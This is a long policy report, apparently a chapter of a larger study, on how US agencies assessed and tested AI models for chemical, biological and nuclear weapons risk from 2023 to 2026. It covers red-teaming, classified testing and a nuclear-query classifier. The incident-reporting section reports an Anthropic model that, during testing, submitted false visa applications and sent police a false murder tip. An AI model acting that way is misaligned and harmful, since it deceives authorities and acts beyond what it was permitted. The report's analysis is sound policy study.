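The officials attributed part of the risk to "known limitations" in American biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement. They wrote that these limitations, combined with growing use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, "both intentional and unintentional", which includes laboratory accidents as well as weapons. According to FedScoop, the country also had no "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for overseeing AI research, and agencies found it harder to share information because each handled only part of the subject.

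Callahan mentioned one specific gap, telling Nover that it "would be great" to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in force. Congress had let these security rules for plants that hold dangerous chemicals lapse in 2023. The rules did not address AI, but they helped guard the supply of materials, which Annex B treats as an obstacle for attackers.

The main recommendations, as FedScoop, MeriTalk and Nextgov describe them, were to:

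- set criteria for keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases that developers use to train AI, or for protecting it;
- write standard test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses";
- agree on a common way to test models before release, with outside testers taking part, and to report hazards afterwards;
- help developers decide how much of a model's code and weights to release, and guard the rest against theft;
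- check the identity of people who use high-risk scientific tools, and oversee remote laboratories more closely;
- offer a "safe harbor" to people who report dangerous mistakes or discoveries;
- settle across government which information about AI and CBRN weapons to classify.

None of this was binding. Biden had asked for recommendations on regulation and "requirements", but Callahan told Nover that her office was not seeking new powers "in the first instance". It preferred to build on the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. She argued that regulation reacts slowly, and that existing laws on exports, technology transfer and crime gave the government ways to act. She conceded that protecting people from prosecution under the safe harbor might need a new rule.

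On the Washington AI Network podcast, she supported this approach with an example from online advertising. In the early 2000s, companies had promised to regulate themselves, but the standards were so broad that each company applied them differently, which led to a race to the bottom. She wanted detailed common standards so that AI companies would not repeat this. But by her own account, the advertising scheme also lacked real enforcement, which common standards alone would not provide. She thought companies that broke their commitments might face civil penalties under existing law.

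### What the judgments rest on

The office relied heavily on consultation. In the report, Secretary of Homeland Security Alejandro Mayorkas lists outside contributors who closely match the groups Biden had named in the order. Callahan told the Washington AI Network that her staff talked to every major developer of large language models, allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics, then circulated their findings among the other federal agencies several times.

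Biden had told the department to work with these experts to evaluate what the models could do. The accounts in Axios, FedScoop, MeriTalk and Nextgov mention no test results apart from the general remark about failure rates. Neither they nor Callahan, in her two interviews, mentioned any plot, arrest or attempted purchase in which AI played a part. Callahan said the office wanted to give companies guidelines and benchmarks to "red team" their own models, which means attacking them as an adversary would, rather than have the government do it.

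This left the officials dependent on the companies for much of what they knew about the models, and they had doubts about the companies' testing. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the officials found that developers tested their own models in varied ways and had uneven access to CBRN expertise. Callahan said that some had hired chemists and biologists while others used their ordinary security staff. If companies looked for a danger in different ways, their findings are difficult to compare.

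It is unclear how much secret intelligence contributed to the report. Callahan's remark about secrets suggests that she knew more than she could tell a journalist, but she did not say that the report drew on intelligence or had a classified version. Based on what officials made public, the report is best treated as well-informed expert opinion. The wide consultation is a reason to take it seriously, but does not allow readers to check any particular judgment.

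### How worried the officials were

Bloomberg Government called the report a "stark warning", but Callahan sounded much calmer. "AI has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier," she told the Washington AI Network on 1 July 2024, presenting this as her office's finding. Her statement was stronger than the British government's phrase of October 2023, "still limited", which allowed for some effect.

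She was equally definite that AI "is going to lower barriers to entry" for everybody, including malign actors. The two statements are consistent if the first describes mid-2024 and the second later years. Callahan wanted standards in place "now instead of in five years", when the risk might be greater. This is the closest thing to a timeframe in either interview, and it reads more like a reason to act early than a forecast for 2029.

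Writing the report had also made her less worried. She told Nover that she was "more sanguine now", partly because developers were cooperating and partly because "the physical creation of these threats remains hard". She called any such threat "low probability, but high impact", without giving a number. On the podcast she described the report as "clear eyed and not alarmist" and complained about the breathless headings in other people's reports.

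Callahan's calm deserves some weight because she played the threat down when she had an incentive to exaggerate it. Her office had come close to losing its legal authority while her staff were preparing the report, and she presented the finished work as proof of the office's value. However, she also needed the AI companies' goodwill for a voluntary scheme, which may have given her a reason to understate the threat. "Not yet easier" is also a strong claim about uplift, and she described no comparison of people working with and without AI to support it.

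### The National Academies study

The other study Biden had ordered, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), appeared in March 2025. Fuller (2025) announced it on the Academies' behalf in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. A committee of experts reviewed published research and held three public meetings between August and October 2024, using no classified information. The committee stated that the study, which focused on what the science allows, was "not intended to be a threat assessment".

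The committee gave uplift a symbol, ∆AI, and examined it for three tasks that someone might want to misuse AI for:

- **Designing toxins and other single molecules.** Existing tools could already do this, but the harm would probably stay local.
- **Making an existing pathogen more virulent.** Tools might model some specific features, but poor data and the complexity of living systems held them back.
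- **Designing a new virus from nothing.** No available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one. It considered this the most serious possibility, because such a virus might cause a pandemic.

The difference comes from the available data. The protein-prediction program AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment over decades. No comparable dataset links viruses' genes to how they spread or cause disease. All three findings describe the tools of early 2025, and the committee expected them to become outdated. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide in advance what new data or capability should trigger a reassessment of the risk. For example, if a model could predictably generate a new virus able to reproduce, the government should immediately assess the weapons risk.

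DHS and the National Academies committee both thought that AI helped most with ideas and design, and that physical production was a serious obstacle. Both also thought that new kinds of laboratories could reduce that obstacle. DHS worried about remotely operated laboratories, and the National Academies expected that better automated laboratories might make building and testing easier. Because the two groups used separate methods, their findings give each other some support, although they probably heard from many of the same specialists.

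DHS and the National Academies disagreed about data. DHS wanted criteria for excluding or protecting sensitive information, such as genetic sequences associated with disease or toxicity. In its chapter on data, the National Academies committee replied, in effect, that nobody can define such criteria, because researchers can't easily tell which training examples cause a neural network to make a given prediction. They therefore can't pick out a few data points whose removal would block dangerous predictions but leave useful ones intact, such as the prediction that a vaccine built on a modified virus will not cause disease. Officials would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would harm medical research.

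This objection is strong against a narrow list of forbidden data but weaker against restricting who can use the data. DHS had mentioned "protection" as well as exclusion, and the committee described an American health research programme that lets approved scientists analyse records without taking them away. The committee's argument also implies that withholding data could work, because if tools can't design a virus when the data don't exist, keeping such data scarce would keep the tools weak. The dispute is mainly about whether the added safety justifies the lost research.

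The committee also identified a problem with the DHS plan for standard test questions. It noted that most tests of chatbots for biological risk measure how well a model answers scientific questions, not whether it can give a malicious person effective help. No one knows what a given score means either, and setting a threshold for "unacceptably dangerous" answers would require knowing that.

Unlike the DHS officials, the National Academies committee cited its sources throughout, so readers can trace a claim to the research behind it. The committee studied specialist software, which takes some expertise to misuse. The research is often thin, and the National Academies acknowledge a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of these tools. The committee left out general chatbots, although it noted that most earlier risk assessments had concentrated on them. Biden's definition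 had singled out non-experts, and chatbots are the AI they are most likely to use. DHS did cover chatbots, but its published case rests on consultation, so neither study provides a measurement of how much a chatbot helps a novice.

### The yearly Homeland Threat Assessments

DHS also publishes a general survey of threats to the country. Its Office of Intelligence and Analysis, part of the US intelligence community, released the 2024 edition on 14 September 2023 (Benjamin, 2023, *Department of Homeland Security Releases 2024 Homeland Threat Assessment*), six weeks before Biden signed the order. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Threat Assessment 2024* (2023) covers CBRN weapons in a single text box. The analysts expected CBRN threats to persist into 2024, but judged that deliberate use against the United States "will likely be limited".

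On the American scale, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. A strict reading leaves at least a 20 percent chance that deliberate use would not be limited, which the analysts can hardly have meant. "Limited" is vaguer, since it might refer to the number of attacks, their size or both.

The analysts mentioned AI in only one sentence of the box, writing that its growing connection with scientific research, especially biotechnology, raises the potential for people to create new chemical compounds that endanger public health, deliberately or by accident. They did not mention terrorists or connect AI with nuclear or radiological weapons. In the summary at the front, they discussed AI as a tool for disinformation and hacking. They also expected violent extremists to keep using weapons that are accessible and easy to use, and few CBRN weapons are accessible or easy to use. On their evidence, they wrote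 only that the assessment reflects insights from the department, the intelligence community and other "stakeholders".

The next edition came out in October 2024, after the AI report. ASIS International quotes its judgment that "lone offenders and small groups" posed the greatest threat of attacks with little or no warning. The edition identified domestic extremists and criminals as the most likely users of CBRN materials. They would usually lack a laboratory and scientific training, so they could learn the most from a chatbot but would still have the most left to do before they could use such materials.

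### What became of the order and the office

In June 2024 a DHS spokesperson told Nextgov that the weapons office would explore how to put the recommendations into practice through existing federal coordination groups and efforts led by the White House. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the order behind the DHS report, on 20 January 2025, nearly two months before the National Academies study appeared. The revocation did not withdraw the report.

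In July 2024, Callahan told the Washington AI Network that Congress had suspended the office's termination. In its fiscal year 2026 budget request, the Trump administration proposed dissolving the office and dividing its work among other parts of DHS.

Some of the legal gaps remain. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (updated November 2026) finds no single federal law on biological safety and security. The only enforceable penalties come from a programme that covers certain dangerous agents and toxins. A White House policy of July 2026 restricts high-risk biological research but generally does not restrict purely computational work unless a country or organisation of concern takes part. Another, of 5 November, requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check the customer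 and the order. These duties apply to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to companies that build AI models.

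## The US national security memorandum of October 2024 and classified model testing

The DHS report of April 2024 relied mainly on conversations with experts. On 24 October 2024, President Biden ordered agencies to test AI models themselves, partly in secret. His *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), which officials call NSM-25, divided the testing by type of weapon. President Trump replaced it in June 2026, and the public text of his version does not mention CBRN weapons.

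A president uses a memorandum to give orders, not to assess a threat, and no analyst has to attach a probability or confidence level to it. Readers have to infer how dangerous Biden thought AI was from what he told agencies to do.

The memorandum says little directly about the danger. It states that current and near-future systems "could pose significant" risks through misuse and accidents, which is a weak claim. It states much more firmly that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" American AI, but that judgment is about theft. On weapons, it gives no probability and describes no attacker. It calls for testing whether models could "accelerate" weapons development or "exacerbate" threats. Both verbs imply a comparison with doing the work without AI, but the memorandum does not specify that baseline.

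The testing orders in NSM-25 suggest that officials found the danger plausible but had not yet measured it. They would probably not have built a testing programme for a danger they had ruled out, and they would have had less need for one if they already knew the answer. Assistant Secretary Callahan had publicly expressed a similar view of the danger that July.

### Who was to test for which weapon

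Biden set his deadlines in days from signature. The table converts them to dates.

| Risk | Who leads | Kind of test | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute | Unclassified, before release | At least two models by 22 April 2025 |
| Chemical and biological | Energy Department, DHS and the institute | Classified | Roadmap by 22 May 2025, pilot project by 21 July 2025 |
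| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Classified and unclassified | Ability to test by 21 February 2025, first results by 22 April 2025 |
| Cyberattacks | National Security Agency | Classified | Ability to test by 21 February 2025 |

The AI Safety Institute was a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Biden made it the main contact for AI companies and told other agencies to send it their test results within 30 days. He also wanted it to publish guidance on how to measure whether a model could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons. All testing was voluntary for the companies.

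Testing of AI models for nuclear risks was further along than classified testing for chemical and biological risks. Biden gave the Energy Department four months to "seek to develop" a working system for nuclear-risk tests. For chemical and biological weapons, he asked only for a plan within seven months and a pilot project within nine. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to help judge whether the proposed tests were feasible.

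President Biden's 2023 executive order had put biological weapons first, so it would be a mistake to infer that he worried less about biology. A better explanation is that the planners had to consider, among other things, how to keep outsiders from misreading the tests as "offensive capability development". The United States has joined treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. If its officials secretly asked an AI model to help design such weapons, even only to see whether it could, another government might reasonably suspect a weapons programme. Testing AI models on nuclear weapons raises less suspicion because the United States openly has them.

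Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, and the earliest testing deadline was day 120. All the testing deadlines therefore fell to the next administration.

### The classified annex

NSM-25 also has a classified annex. In the public text, Biden describes it as covering further sensitive issues, "including countering adversary use of AI" that threatens national security. Officials told the news agency AFP, in a story SpaceDaily carried, that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* quotes Maher Bitar, a White House official, announcing in June 2024, before the memorandum was issued, that a portion would remain classified.

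The existence of the annex doesn't support any conclusion about AI and CBRN weapons. The annex would be a natural place for a government view on whether AI was helping foreign states with such weapons, but "adversary threats" also covers hacking, espionage and AI on the battlefield, and the annex may contain orders and little assessment.

### How nuclear testing works

Within the Department of Energy, the job went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* describes the agency as responsible for leading the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

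The public knows the procedure mainly from Biden's instructions. A company can give NNSA a model, or NNSA can download an "open-weight" model, which is available to anyone. Staff run the model on computers that can hold secret data and test it with automated sets of questions, and human experts red-team it. Biden gave them 30 days from receiving a model to finish a first evaluation.

The memorandum called for tests of models both unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen material. A chatbot that refuses a question may still have learned the answer, so testing only the public version would understate what someone could get by retraining a stolen or downloaded copy.

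The President was to receive the findings at least once a year, with a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting and a statement on how adequate the test methods were. Biden did not order the findings to be published.

Part of the reason is legal. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing and making nuclear weapons is "restricted data", which the government treats as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. The correct answers to a serious test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge are therefore secret, and so is a transcript showing which ones the model got right. Biden's officials also seem to have considered that a model might produce secrets by itself, because the recommendations to the President had to cover ways to prevent "unauthorized disclosure of restricted data".

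This explains why the questions and answers stay hidden, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a general finding, such as whether a given model would help a physicist more than a textbook does.

### What NNSA's work with Anthropic made public

The best-documented case is NNSA's work with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A private company can't easily judge nuclear risk alone because information about nuclear weapons is "particularly sensitive", according to the press release in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Assessing the risk therefore requires both Anthropic's model and NNSA's secret information.

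According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), NNSA spent a year red-teaming Claude and listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* adds that the developers tested it on more than 300 invented prompts, to avoid using customers' conversations, and that NNSA checked whether it had sorted them correctly. By August 2025 Anthropic was using the classifier on real conversations and planned to share the approach with other companies.

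Axios reports that in tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries, missed 5.2 percent and raised no false alarms. Anthropic gives an overall accuracy of 96 percent in preliminary testing. If both figures describe the same test, about 77 percent of the prompts were harmful, because missing 5.2 percent of those would produce the overall error rate of 4 percent. With 300 prompts, roughly 70 would be harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 4 percent would have about a 6 percent chance of flagging none of them. A 4 percent false-alarm rate would be serious in ordinary use, where nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics is a student or merely curious.

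These figures describe the filter, not how much Claude could have helped a weapons builder without it. NNSA's year of red-teaming was presumably meant to find that out, but neither Anthropic nor NNSA published the results. The filter is weak evidence that there was something to block. A careful company might well install one even if the tests had found very little, because the burden of filtering is small compared with the harm that could follow from underestimating a nuclear risk.

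The testing lasted a year and had ended by August 2025, so it must have begun before Biden signed NSM-25 in October 2024, and NNSA evidently did not need the memorandum to test models. The testing continued after Trump took office.

### A new name, and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on his first day in office but left NSM-25 in place for more than 16 months, though the memorandum can't have had much force by the end of that time. Klare (2026) notes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that soon after his inauguration Trump also told senior officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models.

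The testing continued after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026), Lutnick told CAISI to be the industry's main contact for testing and to run unclassified evaluations of risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden had given the institute almost the same work, and neither list includes nuclear weapons.

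The following month, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's fullest public statement on the subject. It says that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including in the development of CBRNE weapons (the E stands for explosives). It also gives a reason for testing American models that Biden had not spelled out, which is that American companies lead, so the risks in their models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

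This threat judgment is no more exact than Biden's, but it comes from an administration hostile to AI regulation. The two administrations disagreed about most of AI policy, yet both thought the question worth testing, which makes it less likely that the worry was only a matter of party politics.

The plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models, working with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in these weapons. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed this as consistent with NSM-25. It also pointed out that most frontier systems are language models, which pose different biological risks from AI trained on biological data, so a programme aimed at chatbots could miss the specialist tools that the National Academies studied. The plan also called for screening synthetic DNA orders, which the White House policy of November 2026 on certified suppliers now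 partly implements.

The White House's AI Action Plan is a list of recommendations. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) praised its passage on testing but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did. The executive orders issued in June 2026 addressed a different subject.

### The two directives of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it he told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop "a classified benchmarking process", meaning secret standard tests, and to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The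 scheme is voluntary, and Trump expressly ruled out reading it as a licensing system.

The classified tests cover only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would not meet the definition. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that classifying the process may limit transparency and let the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public. Officials might therefore add biology later, and outsiders might not learn of it.

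Three days later Trump signed the memorandum that "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. Trump asked for tests of whether the government's own AI systems are reliable and secure, and for joint red-team exercises with companies as one way to protect American models from theft. He also told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the country, which could include AI used in weapons programmes.

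NSPM-11 does not contain the words "chemical", "biological", "radiological" or "nuclear". It does not mention CAISI either, and Trump did not address it to the Secretary of Commerce. Biden's testing deadlines, the yearly reports to the President and the plan for classified chemical and biological tests all lost their basis on 5 June 2026.

The tests may still have continued. Trump did not forbid them, and he promised a new classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September, "to address sensitive national security issues". The annex could include orders to test for CBRN risk, but it is also possible that no such orders exist.

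### A testing centre that stopped publishing

CAISI's public role shrank over the same months. CIO Dive reported that in May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their new models before release, then took the announcement down. At the end of September, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

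The US centre for AI safety has also stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped, and in November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director. One lost the job within days of being hired, and the next resigned within months.

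Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff now report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that politicians could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think the centre may gain influence and money by being closer to the President. Readers can't tell who is right because they have no published findings from before and after the change to compare.

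### The instruction to report incidents

In late September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Within days, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

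The Force first acted on 9 October, after Anthropic told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 false visa applications through a public website during testing. Police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, printed the Force's full response, which said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that this is "not optional".

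In their short statement, the officials did not define an incident, name the office that should receive reports or cite a law. Curi and colleagues note that the officials also did not explain what would happen to a company that did not report an incident. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the instruction a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI firms.

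For CBRN weapons, the usefulness of incident reporting depends almost entirely on what counts as an incident. Gold describes the instruction as covering "rogue behavior", which suggests models that act without permission. A person who spends a week asking a chatbot for help with a nerve agent is a different case, because the model has done nothing on its own and may have refused every time. Requiring companies to report such users would give officials evidence about intentions, whereas companies that have to report only misbehaving models could comply in full without telling the government anything about would-be attackers.

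### What is still in force

| Text | CBRN content | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, October 2024 | Tests for all four types of weapon | Rescinded on 5 June 2026 |
| Lutnick's instructions to CAISI, June 2025 | Unclassified biological and chemical tests | No announced withdrawal |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Tests for CBRNE risks, DNA screening | Recommendations only |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | None, cyber only | In force |
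| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | None in the public text | In force, with a secret annex due by 3 September |
| Reporting instruction, 9 October 2026 | None specific | In force, with no stated penalty |

The clearest public instruction to test for biological and chemical risk comes from a cabinet secretary rather than the President, and the body that received it no longer publishes. The public texts now contain no presidential order to test for nuclear or radiological risk.

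### What the government may know that the public does not

The classified tests would let officials check whether a model's advice is correct. Only someone with access to restricted data can tell whether a chatbot's fluent answer about nuclear weapons would work, so outside researchers can't judge this. Government testers can also see models early. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic (2025) described giving US and UK government testers access to its systems at various stages of development.

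Officials can also combine the results with intelligence. Biden had told DHS to supply "threat and risk information" to help interpret the chemical and biological tests. A finding that a model helps with one difficult step is much more alarming if a known group is stuck at that step, and outsiders cannot make that connection.

Even so, the classified results may be less decisive than people imagine. Automated questions and expert red-teaming don't measure how much a model helps a novice, and Biden did not order a study that would. Agencies may have run one anyway, but the measurement is missing from the public documents and may be missing from the classified results too.

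Very little of this evidence is public. Before the change of administration, the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which included tests of biological capabilities. The results were unclassified, and the models are now far out of date. On the nuclear side, a filter and its scores are public. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that the White House was working with companies on further safety measures and keeping those secret too.

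## The US intelligence community's annual threat assessments, 2023 to 2026

The Annual Threat Assessment, a yearly document of roughly 30 to 40 pages, is the public's source for what American intelligence analysts think of the danger of AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. In the four editions from 2023 to 2026, the clearest link between AI and CBRN weapons is half a sentence about chemical weapons in the 2024 edition. The 2026 edition has a section on AI and a detailed one on weapons of mass destruction, but neither connects the two.

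### How the agencies produce it

The agencies cite Section 617 as the legal basis for the assessment, but the report is older than that law. Global Relay's *Lethal drugs the focus of Annual Threat Assessment from US Intelligence* says the assessment goes back nearly 20 years. The National Intelligence Council prepares the text with all the agencies. The Director of National Intelligence, joined by the heads of the CIA, the FBI and other agencies, then presents it to the Senate and House intelligence committees.

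The assessments look about a year ahead. The 2023 edition covered threats "during the next year", and editions since 2024 have covered threats "primarily during the next year", which leaves room for later dangers. The information can be several weeks old at publication. ODNI (2023) released the 2023 edition on 8 March, seven weeks after its information cut-off of 18 January, and ODNI (2024) released the 2024 edition on 11 March, seven weeks after its cut-off of 22 January. In 2026 the cut-off was only four days before the first hearing.

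The public text has no citations. In Senate testimony in March 2025, the U.S. Intelligence Community said the whole assessment drew on intelligence collection, information from open sources and the private sector, and analysts' expertise. That statement covers topics from fentanyl to satellites, so it is about as useful to a reader as the source statement in the British government's Annex B. The analysts often write "probably" or "almost certainly", which fit the American yardstick, but on new technology they mostly write "could". They attach no confidence level to the passages on AI or on chemical and biological weapons discussed below.

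### 2023: biology without AI

The information cut-off for the 2023 edition was seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the technology section doesn't mention generative AI. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote there that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could "prevent dangerous outcomes". It judged that combinations of new technologies were likely to produce breakthroughs, which "could lead to the rapid development of asymmetric threats", meaning ways for a weaker side to hurt a stronger one. The section doesn't give an example of such a threat or name anyone who might pose one.

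That edition has a separate section on biological weapons. The analysts thought that poor preparation for COVID-19, false stories about American biological weapons and doubts about the virus's origins "may inspire some adversaries" to consider developing such weapons. They named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but as governments that spread the false stories. They also wrote that advances in bioinformatics (using computers to analyse biological data), synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genome editing "could enable development of novel biological weapons" that are harder to detect, trace and treat.

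AI is not on that list, though bioinformatics comes close to it. The pages on terrorism don't mention CBRN weapons.

### 2024: half a sentence on chemical weapons

The 2024 edition links AI to new chemical weapons, as press accounts reported, but only very loosely. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that advances in AI could have huge economic effects and also "unintended consequences", such as deepfakes, misinformation and "the development of AI-generated computer viruses or new chemical weapons".

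The analysts didn't say who would develop the weapons. "Unintended" presumably refers to the intentions of the companies and scientists who build the AI, since people don't ordinarily make chemical weapons by accident. The analysts also gave no probability. The sentence uses "potentially" for the economic effects, but it is unclear whether the word also covers the chemical weapons, or whether "AI-generated" applies only to the viruses.

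The most informative word is "new", which suggests designing substances that didn't exist before rather than a beginner asking a chatbot about old ones. The National Academies committee reached a compatible finding a year later, judging that existing tools could already help design toxins and other single molecules. In the same passage of the intelligence assessment, the analysts also described AI that predicts how a possible drug will behave in the body. That may be why chemical weapons came to mind, but they didn't draw the connection.

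The 2024 passage looks like a shorter version of an idea already in circulation, and it was probably not based on new intelligence. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office, which is part of the same intelligence community, published a similar remark about AI and new chemical compounds in its own annual assessment.

It also appears under the heading "Disruptive Technology". The section on weapons of mass destruction begins a page later and doesn't mention AI. In that section, the analysts wrote that the use of chemical weapons "could increase in the near future", citing Syria's use of chlorine and sarin against its opponents and North Korea's and Russia's use of chemical agents in targeted killings. These states already had the weapons, so a model that explained chemistry would have helped them little. The analysts also judged that China, Russia, North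 Korea and Iran could probably still make and use disease agents and toxins, and they repeated the list of four fields from the year before.

The edition's pages on terrorism are the most relevant to chatbots. The analysts expected terrorists to remain interested in chemical, biological and radioactive attacks, and reported that extremists were sharing "instructions of varied credibility" online. An AI model might help a novice who has such instructions but can't tell which are good, though the analysts didn't raise that possibility.

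### 2025: a document organised by adversary

The U.S. Intelligence Community organized its 2025 assessment by actor, starting with criminals and terrorists, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It dropped the general sections on technology and weapons, where a sentence like the one from 2024 would naturally have gone.

This edition discusses AI mainly in relation to China. The analysts judged that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They listed surveillance, healthcare, scientific innovation and "intelligent weapons" among China's uses of AI. They also thought China's armed forces probably planned to use large language models for deception, fake news and "attack networks".

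On the next page, the assessment states that China "most likely possesses capabilities relevant to chemical and biological warfare". Neither passage refers to the other. The pages on terrorism report that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had published bomb-making instructions but do not mention CBRN weapons.

### 2026: more on AI, and still no link

The 2026 edition has a section on AI, about a page long. The U.S. Intelligence Community called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and wrote that humans must keep control of it. Most of the section is about competition with China, the supply of advanced chips, and AI's uses in war and intelligence work.

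The analysts came closest to addressing AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction when they wrote that AI "has the potential to aid in weapons and systems design". They were most likely thinking of missiles, aircraft and drones, because the preceding sentence is about the defence industry and the choice of targets in recent wars, and the rest of the quoted sentence is about hacking and uncrewed vehicles. Read literally, though, "weapons" could include CBRN weapons such as nerve agents. The phrase gives no probability on either reading.

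The section on weapons of mass destruction is long and in places quite specific. According to the analysts:

- Russia has used Novichok nerve agents in two assassination attempts since 2018, and its military has used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022.
- China probably has chemical and biological warfare capabilities that threaten American and allied forces.
- North Korea keeps its chemical weapons and continues to pursue pathogens that cause highly infectious diseases.
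- Iran, before the war that began in February 2026, had not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes.
- Most states with chemical or biological programmes developed the weapons for limited uses such as targeted killings, though some have recently pursued large-scale capabilities for the battlefield.

The 2026 section does not mention AI. It repeats the earlier list of four fields, now with the warning that they "could lead to novel biological threats" or to accidental releases. Nearly the same list appeared in the 2023, 2024 and 2026 assessments, while AI models went from writing passable essays to doing research. The wording seems to have been carried over from year to year, so it probably doesn't reflect three separate decisions to leave AI out.

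The terrorism section of the 2026 edition doesn't mention AI or CBRN weapons. It describes a lone offender as the most likely source of an attack inside the United States, and its examples are a man who drove into a crowd in New Orleans and an attacker in Boulder, Colorado. The 2026 edition therefore takes no position on whether AI is helping states or terrorists obtain CBRN weapons.

| Edition | On AI | On chemical and biological weapons | On the two together |
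|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Spreading too fast to "prevent dangerous outcomes"; no actor named | "Some adversaries" may consider biological weapons; new biotechnology "could enable" novel ones | No link in the technology, biological weapons or terrorism sections |
| 2024 | "Unintended consequences"; Chinese and Russian uses | Russia, China, Iran and North Korea "probably" able to make and use pathogens and toxins; terrorists interested | AI advances may lead to "new chemical weapons"; no actor or probability |
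| 2025 | China aims to lead by 2030; its military probably plans to use language models for deception | China "most likely" has relevant capabilities | No link in the sections on China or terrorists |
| 2026 | "Potential to aid in weapons and systems design"; China the main rival | Programmes in Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, in some detail | None |

### What the director told Congress

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the 2026 assessment to the Senate committee on 18 March and to the House committee the next day. Neither her two spoken opening statements nor the written version that ODNI (2026) published for the Senate connects AI with CBRN weapons.

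All three repeat the phrase about "weapons and systems design" and tie it to threats that "could manifest on the battlefield", which supports the narrower reading of the phrase. In a separate sentence a little later, Gabbard said that "advancing chemical and biological warfare capabilities" were a growing threat, but she didn't say what was advancing them.

The statements go further than the assessment on some points. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, told senators that wide use of AI "poses serious risks", and warned of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She was much firmer about hacking than about weapons design, where she said only that AI had "potential". She said AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats, and cited an August 2025 case in which hackers used an AI tool to extort governments, health services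 and religious institutions.

### How much silence is worth

How far should the 2026 edition reassure anyone? That depends on how often analysts who were worried would have published the worry.

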